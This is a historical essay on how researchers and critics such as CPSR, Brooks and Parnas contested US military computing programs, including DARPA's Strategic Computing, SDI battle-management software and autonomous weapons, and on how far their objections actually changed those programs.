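# How researchers contested military AI programs, from Strategic Computing to autonomous weapons

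## What were these programs, and how can a critic's influence on them be judged?

Since the 1980s, computer scientists, physicists and roboticists have publicly opposed military programs that depend on computers to perceive, reason or decide in place of people. The early disputes were mostly American and concerned two programs that began in 1983. Strategic Computing aimed to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a plan to stop nuclear missiles in flight. In the 2010s the debate shifted to weapons that choose their own targets and reached the United Nations. Employees of technology companies also began to object to their employers' contracts with the Pentagon. Many of the critics worked in the fields the programs drew on, including American computer science, which the Defense Department had largely funded, mostly through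 one small agency.

### DARPA and its way of spending money

The Eisenhower administration created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It was called ARPA until 1972, when Congress added "Defense" to remind the agency that it worked for the Defense Department. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It looks for people in universities and companies who might produce something radically new, and funds their work. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the agency's 1981 staff at 147 and its budget at $576 million. About half the staff were program managers, so each had on average close to $8 million a year to give out.

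From 1962, ARPA had a separate branch for computing, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Unlike the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research, IPTO did not send proposals to outside scientists for review. Its program managers, typically researchers on leave from a university for a couple of years, relied on their own judgment. A manager with an idea had to convince two people, the head of IPTO and the head of ARPA. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes one veteran who called this short chain "the joy of ARPA". Money could follow within weeks, sometimes days, and often ran for several years.

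The managers preferred large teams to individuals and did not have to spread the money around the country. Most of it went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and in the early years it came with hardly any conditions. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, said of the 1960s, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". People also moved back and forth between giving out the money and receiving it. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of IPTO, helped a former MIT colleague develop a proposal for a big computing project there, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to direct the project.

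Roland and Shiman found surprisingly little complaint about this system, and even researchers outside the circle tended to grant that the results were good. But outsiders who disliked what DARPA was doing had no review panel to object to, and the specialists best able to judge a project were often people the same office funded. Critics also had no other funder of that size to turn to, since the Defense Department supplied about 60 percent of federal money for computer science research between 1976 and 1995, by the National Research Council's count.

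### Vietnam and the Mansfield Amendment

The Vietnam War made Pentagon research funding a political issue. Students protested against the war and defence research on campus, and the pressure led some universities to change their policies. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) describes how, from the war years on, engineers and computer scientists also urged bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery to speak out against military uses of their work and against Pentagon-funded research. In a public statement in 1984, some computer scientists rejected those calls and settled for a narrower idea of professional responsibility.

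Congress had acted much sooner, in November 1969, when *Public Law 91-121*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1970, barred the Pentagon from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision was called the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who thought that the Pentagon should stick to its primary business and leave basic research to civilian agencies. It required a military purpose but did not specify who should decide what counted as one, so it was narrower than the ban on basic research that Roland and Shiman describe.

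In practice the Pentagon decided which projects met the law's requirement. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these decisions in 1970 at Mansfield's request. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* reports that the Pentagon had issued no common criteria and that each service used its own. The Army's field offices disqualified 28 projects with money in that year's budget, and headquarters reinstated half of them. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, while its final reviewers rejected 47. Altogether the services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects, saving about 2 percent of the research budget in fiscal 1970. The disqualified projects included a 14-year-old Navy study of tooth decay and Air Force research on the theory of violent social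 protest. ARPA read the law more broadly than the services did and disqualified nothing, though GAO had doubts about several of its projects, including one that spent nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural science.

Congress replaced the rule in October 1970 with a looser one. Under the new wording, which the U.S. Code (2011) preserves, a project needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the Secretary of Defense. The original rule still had lasting effects. The National Research Council concluded that the amendment and the political mood behind it shortened the time horizons of government research, and of defence research in particular. Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, remembered more paperwork and taking on more development work so that he could defend the research. In 1975 a new DARPA director, George Heilmeier, began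 asking what each proposal's milestones were and how its success would be measured. At the start of the decade IPTO had spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research, and under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed. Mansfield had wanted the Pentagon to stop funding basic science, but the computer scientists it continued to fund ended up working closer to military use than before.

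### Strategic Computing, SDI and autonomous weapons

Strategic Computing ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion on top of DARPA's ordinary spending on computers. The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the first five years at about $600 million and promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The research came in layers. At the bottom were faster chips, then computers that run many processors in parallel, then AI software, including expert systems, which apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. At the top stood three demonstrations, one for each service: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for a Navy carrier group. (Battle management is the computing that tracks targets, assigns weapons and coordinates a force in combat.)

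The demonstrations were partly a way of selling the research. Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, who conceived the program, wanted to build up the underlying technology and trusted that uses would follow. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that generals and members of Congress would pay only for products they could picture. By his own account, Cooper also "unabashedly" used Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers, to argue for the program, although he and Kahn thought the Japanese were far behind. The program's own managers thus disagreed about its goals from the start, so anyone who claims to have changed those goals has to say whose they were. After about 1990, the program disappeared into a wider government effort on supercomputers and networks, as John Alic noted in *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues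 in Science and Technology.

SDI came from the White House. President Reagan announced it in March 1983 as an effort to build a defence that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles before they reached their targets. A separate Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran it. Much of the work predated the announcement. According to Roland and Shiman, officials gathered existing missile-defence research from around the government, found that it came to $1.6 billion, and added $400 million so that the total would seem to match the president's rhetoric. Such a defence would have had only minutes to act, so it depended on battle-management software, which drew computer scientists into the argument.

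Strategic Computing and SDI were separate programs under separate management, but the public often took Strategic Computing for a part of SDI, and some critics suspected that it was a place to hide SDI's costs. The two were easy to confuse because their names were alike, they were launched in the same year, and DARPA housed some of the missile-defence work until the new SDI office took it over. In its October 1983 plan, DARPA had even used defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme example of a task in which people would have to rely almost completely on automation. Cooper was glad the programs were separate. He did not expect the SDI technologies to succeed in his lifetime, and he handed over as many of them as he could. A critic who helped to shrink SDI did not necessarily affect Strategic Computing.

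The debate over autonomous weapons does not centre on a single program. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Several countries' armed forces have pursued such systems because they are fast and because a radio link to a human operator can fail. DARPA already envisaged "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack in its 1983 plan. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American organisation as new as the program, objected to "killer robots" at the time, but an international coalition of campaign groups did not begin calling for a ban until 2013, a year after the Pentagon issued a policy on autonomy in weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed the matter in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular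 kinds of arms. The campaigners want a rule that binds states rather than a cut in a program's budget.

### Judging arguments and their effects

Critics of these projects have relied on two sorts of objection. A feasibility argument holds that nobody can make a system work as promised, or that nobody can know beforehand whether it will. An argument of principle would stand even if the system worked perfectly. For example, the objection that a robot tank's cameras cannot tell a soldier from a child is about feasibility, and better cameras might resolve it. The objection that no machine should hold the power to kill is one of principle, because it would apply however good the cameras were. "Principle" here covers more than ethics, and includes the fear that a perfect missile shield would tempt its owner to strike first.

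In practice people combine arguments of principle with arguments about feasibility. The critics of Strategic Computing whom Roland and Shiman describe thought it was wrong to let machines make life-and-death decisions, and also that computers were too unreliable to make them. This makes it harder to tell afterwards which argument had an effect, if either did. An official who wants a working system has more reason to listen to an argument about feasibility than to one of principle. But engineers may one day refute the feasibility argument by making the system reliable, which would leave the argument of principle intact.

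A program can change in its budget, its goals, its technical design, the rules that bind it, or the people and institutions that do the work, and any of these can change without the others. The Mansfield Amendment, for example, changed the rules for every Pentagon research project but barely affected the budget in its first year. A critic made a difference only if the change would not have happened anyway, and programs change for many other reasons, such as when a director leaves, the technology disappoints, or Congress needs to save money.

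DARPA's speech research in the 1970s shows how a critic could be wrongly credited with a funding cut. The agency had been paying for work on computers that understand spoken language, and Heilmeier drastically reduced its support. If a campaigner had spent those years denouncing the research as a tool for eavesdropping, the cut would have looked like a victory. But Roland and Shiman attribute it to the research missing its benchmarks, and Heilmeier would have acted on that with or without a campaign. Speech understanding returned in 1984 as one of the programs within Strategic Computing.

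Timing alone is therefore weak evidence, especially because programs in trouble attract critics. A decision-maker's own record, made at the time, of changing course because of an objection is better evidence. It also helps if the change affected exactly the feature that critics had attacked, while similar programs that nobody attacked carried on as before. Sometimes even good evidence cannot separate the causes. The National Research Council attributes the shorter horizons of defence research to the Mansfield Amendment "and the mood that gave rise to it", and nobody can know what effect that mood would have had without the amendment.

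When a researcher or a university turns down military work, the effect depends on replaceability, meaning how easily someone else can take it on. Sponsors are replaceable too. After the Mansfield reviews, the Air Force decided to drop 26 nuclear physics projects, which had cost $12 million, because it considered them more suitable for civilian agencies. The National Science Foundation's budget request for the following year rose, partly to support good research that the Pentagon had dropped, and GAO approved. Some of that research could therefore continue under another sponsor.

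## What did critics say about Strategic Computing, and what actually changed it?

DARPA issued its plan for Strategic Computing on 28 October 1983, after more than a year of argument inside the agency about how much to promise. In his first draft, in September 1982, Robert Kahn asked for money for microelectronics, fast computers and AI, and left most military uses for later. Robert Cooper wanted a plan he could sell. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist newly arrived from Xerox's Palo Alto research laboratory, rewrite the plan around applications. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory", according to Roland and Shiman, and he agreed to add the timetables Cooper wanted only if nobody's name appeared on the document.

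### The plan and its three applications

The officials behind DARPA's plan began by complaining that existing computers could not cope with surprise. Their example was a radar from a recent war that was supposed to track enemy aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy owned the same radar and worked out how to beat it. Four aircraft would come over the horizon together, then split in four directions, and the radar would jitter around the middle of the group until it lost them all. Engineers at home needed several days to write new software and get it to the front. DARPA wanted machines that could adjust to such a trick on the spot.

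For the Army, DARPA proposed an autonomous land vehicle that would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look over a target and report back. It would have to plan a route, recognise landmarks and steer around obstacles. The agency estimated that this would require an expert system with about 6,500 rules, processing 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and processed 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, while ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million, and the whole computer had to fit into 15 cubic feet.

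The pilot's associate, planned for the Air Force, was to be an electronic crew member that monitored the aircraft's systems and advised on navigation and tactics fast enough to be useful in a dogfight. The Navy's battle-management system would use uncertain reports to work out where enemy ships and aircraft were, suggest ways to strike them, simulate each option, write the operational plan and explain its reasoning to the commander.

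None of the three was designed to open fire by itself, but DARPA had chosen them only as examples of a technology it also wanted for attack vehicles.

A flaw in the schedule turned out to matter more than anything the critics said. The applications were supposed to "pull" the research by setting it hard targets, but the engineers building the vehicle had to start at the same time as the researchers who were meant to invent its vision system. Kahn thought it unrealistic to fix in advance what research would deliver and when. If the inventions came late, the engineers would have to use existing technology.

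### What researchers, officers and Congress heard

Cooper, Kahn and Conway presented the program differently to each audience. They told computer scientists first about equipment and basic technology, then about keeping ahead of Japan, and only then about products for the armed forces. Because the money was new, nobody had to lose a grant to pay for the program, and most of the field was glad to have it. They told admirals and generals about the applications first, because an officer with no interest in chip design might well want a machine that helped a pilot hit his target.

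The most effective argument in Congress was Japanese competition. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford specialist in expert systems whose work DARPA had long funded, published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1983. They warned that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but members of Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and urged the agency to spend well above the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Cooper did not share the alarm, but he later said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983, six weeks after the date on the plan.

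By then Kahn's supporters had backed Strategic Computing as a way to strengthen the research base, the services as a source of military machines, and Congress as a reply to Japan. A participant at a 1985 conference said that for him the program was "already a success. We've got the money." Because these groups wanted different things, the same criticism could have opposite effects on them. A warning that DARPA was building robot soldiers, for example, might trouble a computer scientist but please a colonel.

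### The critics' case

The main opposition came from CPSR, which had begun in 1981 as an electronic discussion group at the same Xerox laboratory that Conway later left for DARPA. Three of its leading members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, set out the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 1984. Two months later they presented it to other computing professionals in Communications of the ACM, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. Computers and People, a computer trade magazine, reprinted that article in 1985. Finn and DuPont (2020) note in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, their history of CPSR, that Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerised American air-defence system.

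Ornstein, Smith and Suchman disputed the plan's central claim, that AI would let military computers adapt to the unexpected. Any computer system, they wrote, with or without AI, is limited "in the range of situations to which it can respond appropriately". A program works within the assumptions its designers made about the world. Adding rules to an expert system lets it handle more cases, but some will always fall outside its range, and the designers cannot list these because they did not anticipate them. In such cases the program may keep running and do something senseless that nobody can predict. War keeps producing these cases because the enemy looks for them. The three critics therefore concluded that AI should not make decisions where an error would be catastrophic, above all decisions about nuclear weapons.

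DARPA's radar story supports this argument at least as well as it supports DARPA's own. The designers had prepared the radar for countermeasures and decoys, but it still failed against a simple manoeuvre they had not imagined. A smarter radar would have dealt with that manoeuvre, but the enemy would then have looked for another.

The argument's force against each part of the program depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An officer can reject a planning program's foolish proposal to redeploy ships, but nobody would have that chance with a machine that answers a supposed missile attack within minutes. The argument also needs to compare machines with people, who misjudge new situations too. The critics' answer, as Computers and People summarized it alongside the article, was that neither humans nor machines can be reliable in the critical moments DARPA had in mind. If that is right, giving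 the decision back to a person would not be enough to make it safe.

CPSR's other main objection was about what the applications would lead to. Its members expected the reconnaissance vehicle to become a robot tank. They asked who would write its rules for opening fire, and how its computer would recognise friendly troops, or women and children in its path. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become one of AI's best-known critics, called the vehicle "a sort of traveling free fire zone". The critics assumed that the armed forces would send such machines into battle even if they were unreliable. Without that assumption, this objection would fit a little awkwardly with the claim that AI would not work, because a robot tank that could not navigate would not be much of a threat.

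Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also disliked DARPA's proposal to tie research goals to military needs instead of letting scientists follow their own course. Jon Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from the 1980s, describes a formerly benevolent sponsor of general research that had become "militant and politicized". Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, wrote an article that used the program as an example of misdirected economic and budgetary policy under Reagan. Ron Newman (1984) told an online AI discussion group about it in *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*.

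In public, CPSR relied mostly on technical arguments, although Finn and DuPont think moral conviction lay behind the early ones. Its members debated among themselves, often with Suchman leading, whether to say that such weapons were wrong or only that they would fail. Technical arguments made sense for a group whose claim to attention was its members' knowledge of computers, but they also meant disputing the state of AI with an agency that could call on most of the country's leading AI researchers.

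### The supporters' reply

Cooper answered the three authors in Communications of the ACM in March 1985, and Ornstein and two other critics published rejoinders in August. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at the Xerox laboratory where CPSR had started, published a more favourable assessment of the program in the same journal that year.

DARPA justified the program in its plan, and Cooper justified it to Congress, by arguing that pilots and commanders in modern combat already had more information than they could absorb and only seconds to act on it. Machines that sorted the information would leave people free "to define objectives and to render judgments". Cooper told a House committee in June 1983 that conventional supercomputers would not help much because they were built for scientific arithmetic, and the armed forces needed machines that could reason with symbols. DARPA also argued that better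 machines would make a major war less likely by helping American forces hold off larger forces.

Part of this is hard to dispute, since the armed forces were going to use computers whatever CPSR said, and a radar that adapts is better than one that does not. But it does not address the decisions the critics cared about most. DARPA's own planners conceded that commanders were "particularly concerned" about what autonomous systems would do during the transition from peace to war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. The planners offered no way to show that a machine would behave well in an untested situation.

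Cooper's testimony on missile defence before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1984 hurt his standing with the critics. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to make a decision before the system fired. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him not to want the missile-defence program "in the hands of a man like you". CPSR's members came to the same view about Strategic Computing. Jacky later wrote of "blustering" replies from the Pentagon and evasions by the computer scientists who sided with it, though he had taken part in the dispute himself.

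### Dissent inside the Pentagon's own review

Two men with much better access than CPSR also doubted the plan. In January 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and Cooper's superior, asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study military uses of the new computing. The inquiry was not fully independent, since Cooper paid for it from DARPA's budget, a DARPA program manager served as its executive secretary, and one of its purposes was to win support for the program within the Pentagon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, chaired it.

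The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) called DARPA "absolutely right" to build the program around its three applications. But Lederberg acknowledged that his members still disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat and when the various applications could be ready. The report also includes a table showing how much progress was still needed. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death system would need 10,000 rules and have to respond within a second.

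The dissenters were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of MITRE, a corporation set up to do the systems engineering for SAGE. Roland and Shiman quote their letters to Lederberg. Brooks thought the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He feared it would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. He would have put the money into powerful small computers, which the market was already improving. The two historians credit him with foreseeing a development that DARPA missed. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their own problems more than they needed more computing power.

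Brooks and Everett's advice changed nothing, mainly because of when and where they gave it. Everett wrote his letter in March 1984 and Brooks wrote his on 22 May, the day before the full board heard the findings. Congress had funded the program the previous December, and DARPA was already signing contracts. When the report came out at the end of 1984, the letters were in its appendices, behind a summary that endorsed the plan. Neither man was trying to stop Strategic Computing, and their objections were only about feasibility. They had reputations, security clearances and seats on the official review, so if they could not change the program, a magazine article published in December 1984 had little chance.

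### Did CPSR's opposition help the program?

Roland and Shiman report that the program benefited from CPSR's opposition, which "enhanced its credibility in the Pentagon". Their only evidence is an interview in 1994, about ten years after the events, with Conway, who had helped to sell the program. This is weak support for a general claim about what Pentagon officials thought, but the claim is believable. Cooper had difficulty persuading the services that an academic research program would produce something they could use, and CPSR was saying publicly that it would produce fighting machines. Roland and Shiman write that uniformed officers saw the same "walking war machines" that the critics saw, and approved of them. Still, the effect cannot have been decisive, because Congress had voted the money before CPSR's best-known article appeared.

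The critics were largely right about the direction of the program. In the summer of 1986 DARPA added a new application called "smart weapons" and gave contracts to seven teams led by big defence companies. The two planned machines were an unmanned aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory and drop bombs, and a bomb that would find its own way to a target. Both needed a computer the size of a soup can. CPSR had said that the research would lead to machines that searched for targets and attacked them, and within three years of the plan DARPA was paying companies to design some. The prediction was less accurate about the vehicle itself, which never carried a weapon. As Roland and Shiman point out in their conclusion, the program also never delivered the autonomous weapons the critics had feared. The critics had read DARPA's intentions correctly, and their low opinion of the technology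 was also correct for the time.

### Where the money went

The first big change came from SDI. Kahn's plan for microelectronics had relied on gallium arsenide, a material for chips that could survive the radiation and electrical pulse of a nuclear explosion. In 1984 Cooper transferred this work to the new missile-defence office, partly so that DARPA would no longer have to pay for an expensive joint venture it had committed to with Rockwell to build a production line. He later regretted the transfer. Largely because of it, Strategic Computing spent $68.2 million in fiscal 1985 instead of the planned $95 million.

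The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which Reagan signed in December 1985, then did much more damage to the program. It imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit, and half of the $11.7 billion to be cut from the 1986 budget had to come from defence. Reagan exempted military pay and SDI, so everything else in the Pentagon lost more. DARPA's leaders then protected their weapons projects at the expense of research, and the agency's two computing offices took 62 percent of its cuts. Strategic Computing's budget had been due to reach $150 million in 1986 but ended up at $116 million, of which Congress had reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

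Strategic Computing thus lost both research and money to SDI, the program whose costs some critics had suspected it of hiding. But Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on parallel computers, later got the SDI office to pay for some of his projects in return for technical advice. The office contributed $15.2 million in 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992.

Nothing in this record suggests that the critics caused the cuts. The law was a response to the deficit and applied across the government. When a committee wanted to cut $42 million from the 1986 request, Senators Jeff Bingaman, Edward Kennedy and John Glenn got the money restored. The cuts also didn't match the critics' complaints. CPSR's main target was AI, but the AI budget for 1986 fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. Funding for parallel computers, which worried the critics much less, fell from nearly $40 million to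 under $25 million.

The shortage delayed the machines that were supposed to run the AI. The battle management and land vehicle projects got fewer parallel computers than expected. Carnegie Mellon had planned to build up to five experimental vehicles for computer vision research but got one. Cooper, Kahn and Conway, who had started the program, all left DARPA in 1985 and were not there to defend it.

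### The end of the land vehicle

The autonomous land vehicle is the best test of whether criticism mattered, because it was the application that CPSR attacked by name, and DARPA did cancel it. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built it, had to show progress in public at regular intervals. To avoid an embarrassing failure in front of visitors, its engineers preferred software that already worked to newer ideas from universities. The fixed demonstration dates in the 1983 schedule thus led the builders to avoid the research they were meant to advance.

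In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour along a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres an hour. That was better than the demonstration required but far short of the original plan's 60 kilometres an hour across country. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and university researchers met at the test site in Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but said that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that the company was looking for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them used it. The test bed alone cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer objected that this one would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

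In Roland and Shiman's account, nobody involved in that decision argued that an autonomous vehicle might shoot the wrong people. The researchers complained that they were learning too little from the vehicle, the officer's objection was, if anything, that it was not enough like a weapon, and the Army did not want it.

### Schwartz's reasons and the critics' reasons

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He compared the agency's usual approach to a swimmer who picks a destination and fights the current to get there. He preferred to act like a surfer and fund work that was already making progress. In his opinion AI was not, because computers were still too slow for it and programs that worked on small problems broke down on large ones. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which can be reached, but not by adding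 more rowers. He thought the field needed new ideas, which a crash program could not supply.

Schwartz toured the laboratories and asked researchers to justify their grants. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a half-hour presentation of measured progress in speech recognition, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz told them that he saw no improvement, because he saw no new ideas. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems, which the Defense Science Board had placed at the core of the military applications, fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

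Schwartz agreed with the critics that the AI of the 1980s could not do what DARPA had promised, but he disagreed about why, and so about what to do. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were describing a limit on every computer system, however complex, and they wanted to keep machines away from certain decisions permanently. Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle and was waiting for faster computers and better ideas. Roland and Shiman say he did not share the philosophical doubts of critics such as Weizenbaum. His position was close to that of Brooks, who had also called the problems unripe, although Brooks was advising the Pentagon on what to buy and Schwartz was deciding which research to support.

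Schwartz's choices suggest that CPSR's arguments did not drive his cuts. An official persuaded by CPSR would have cut autonomous vehicles and battle-management programs first. Schwartz gave more money to Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle, and he seems to have supported a battle-management system for the Army because the Army was keen on it. Most of the money he saved went to parallel computing, his own research field. He had also come under pressure from Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had recruited him and who wanted even deeper cuts in AI. The program's managers had to explain to their superiors what AI had achieved and how to measure its progress, because DARPA had promised Congress a great deal and would soon have to account for it.

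Years of public scepticism about AI may have made such questions easier to ask. CPSR contributed to that scepticism, but so did disappointed customers and many computer scientists with no objection to military work. Roland and Shiman, who interviewed most of the people involved, found no sign that the critics' articles influenced Schwartz or Fields.

### What became of the technology

Strategic Computing never formally ended. In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase that dropped most of the military language and treated machine intelligence as one kind of software among others, but DARPA never released it. The wider government effort on supercomputers absorbed the program, and Congress never asked what had happened to the goal of building intelligent machines.

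The Navy's application was the most successful of the original three. By 1987, staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii were using an expert system to track which ships were ready and to help reassign them. It did in 90 minutes what had taken them about 15 hours. The system advised officers rather than acting by itself, so it was a reasonable use of AI even by the critics' standard. The pilot's associate did well in a 1988 demonstration. DARPA, under political pressure for quick results, then told the Air Force to turn it into a finished product using existing computers. By the end of the 1990s, no such system was flying.

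Elsewhere the results were just as uneven. Speech recognition met or beat its 1983 goals and was adopted in commercial products. A planning system called DART, which DARPA added later, organised the movement of supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers say it repaid everything the program had spent on AI. The general-purpose expert systems that DARPA had counted on most never worked as intended. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (2026) credits the program with having "outlined the framework" for the advances of the following decades. That is generous, because although the planners of 1983 were right about parallel computers and speech, they relied on hand-written rules and gave little weight to neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of most AI today.

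Neural networks soon revived the autonomous vehicle. Carnegie Mellon kept working after DARPA gave up on Martin Marietta's machine in 1988. Its next vehicle, built on an Army truck in the early 1990s, used neural networks to drive itself at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway. A new DARPA program for unmanned ground vehicles, which began in 1991, funded the work. The Gulf War had made smart weapons and unmanned aircraft famous, and this time the Army backed the work from the start.

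## Could the software for a missile shield ever be trusted?

Brooks and Everett had put their doubts about Strategic Computing in letters to the chairman of a Pentagon review, and the letters ended up in an appendix. David Parnas, who held a similar advisory position on SDI, resigned and published his reasons.

SDIO had asked nine scientists, at $1,000 a day each, to serve on a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management and identify the problems computer science would have to solve before a missile defence could be effective. Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, attended the first meeting, thought the problem over and resigned on 28 June 1985. With his letter he sent 17 pages of memoranda arguing that the United States could never have good reason to trust the software. Mohr (1985) reported this in the New York Times two weeks later, in *Scientist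 Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

SDI's supporters could not easily dismiss Parnas as an opponent of military work. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, held a security clearance, still advised the Navy, and said he had no objection to weapons development in general. His views later hardened, and in the 1987 interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* he called the American armed forces "not a force for security in the world". Jacky had raised the software problem in public before Parnas did, in a June 1985 article in The Atlantic, but he had not been on the panel.

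Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who received the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. Offutt had wanted the panel to look for new ones. He was also convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests, but Parnas disagreed.

### The battle the software would have to manage

The rest of the panel continued without Parnas as the Eastport Study Group. According to its *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the best time to hit a Soviet missile was during the several minutes its engines burned, because it was then large, fragile and easy to see. It would then release about ten warheads, probably mixed with decoys, which would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to stop them, as they re-entered the atmosphere, might last 40 seconds.

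The planners wanted at least one layer of defence for each of these phases, with sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit. The software had to detect each launch, track the missile and everything it released, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target, check whether the shot had worked and assign another weapon if it had not.

### Why software surprises the people who write it

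Parnas published his memoranda as eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which Communications of the ACM reprinted that December. In the first, he asked why software fails so much more often than other engineering products, and he did not think bad programmers were the reason.

Most traditional engineering deals with systems described by continuous functions, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. If a bridge holds a ten-tonne lorry and a twelve-tonne lorry, it will hold one of eleven tonnes. Engineers can therefore test a few cases and trust the ones in between. They can't trust software in the same way, because a program can handle the inputs 10 and 12 correctly and still fail on 11 if an instruction somewhere in the code treats 11 differently.

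Without continuity, the obvious alternative is to test every case, but programs have too many states and too little repetition for that. Exhaustive testing worked for early switching equipment, which had few possible states, and it works for computer chips because they consist largely of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, gives an example from the computer scientist John Shore, in which testing a pocket calculator's addition of every pair of eight-digit numbers, at one trial a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

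Parnas wrote that programmers work by trial and error. They write a program expecting it to contain errors, spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they did writing it, and release it when management accepts the rate at which new errors appear. Users then find more. Most software becomes usable this way, but Parnas considered the method inadequate for large programs that must be reliable on first use, as a missile shield's software would have to be.

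### Six features of the missile-defence software

In his second essay Parnas listed the features that made this software different from other large military programs:

- It would have to recognise targets whose behaviour nobody could know for certain before the battle, and tell them from decoys that were just as unfamiliar. Programmers must build assumptions about enemy weapons into such code, for example about how often to take a reading and what to filter out as noise. The enemy could change some of those weapons' characteristics on the day.
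- It would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons while the enemy was destroying or jamming parts of it. Programs can survive breakdowns that are rare, unrelated to each other and familiar from experience, if there is capacity to spare. An attack would meet none of these conditions.
- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flight tests, and errors still appear in combat.
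- The war would be over before anyone could repair the program. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter.
- It would have to meet strict deadlines. Engineers usually ensure this by working out the heaviest possible load in advance, but here the load would depend on what the enemy sent.
- It would be larger than any earlier system, and its sensors and weapons, most with big programs of their own, would keep changing independently of each other.

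The last two make the software hard to write. The unknown targets and the inability to test or repair the software make it impossible to verify, so even a team that had written a perfect program would have no way of knowing. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He was not predicting that the shield would certainly fail. But President Reagan had asked for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and no government would give up its own missiles for a shield it did not trust.

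### Why Parnas expected no rescue from new methods

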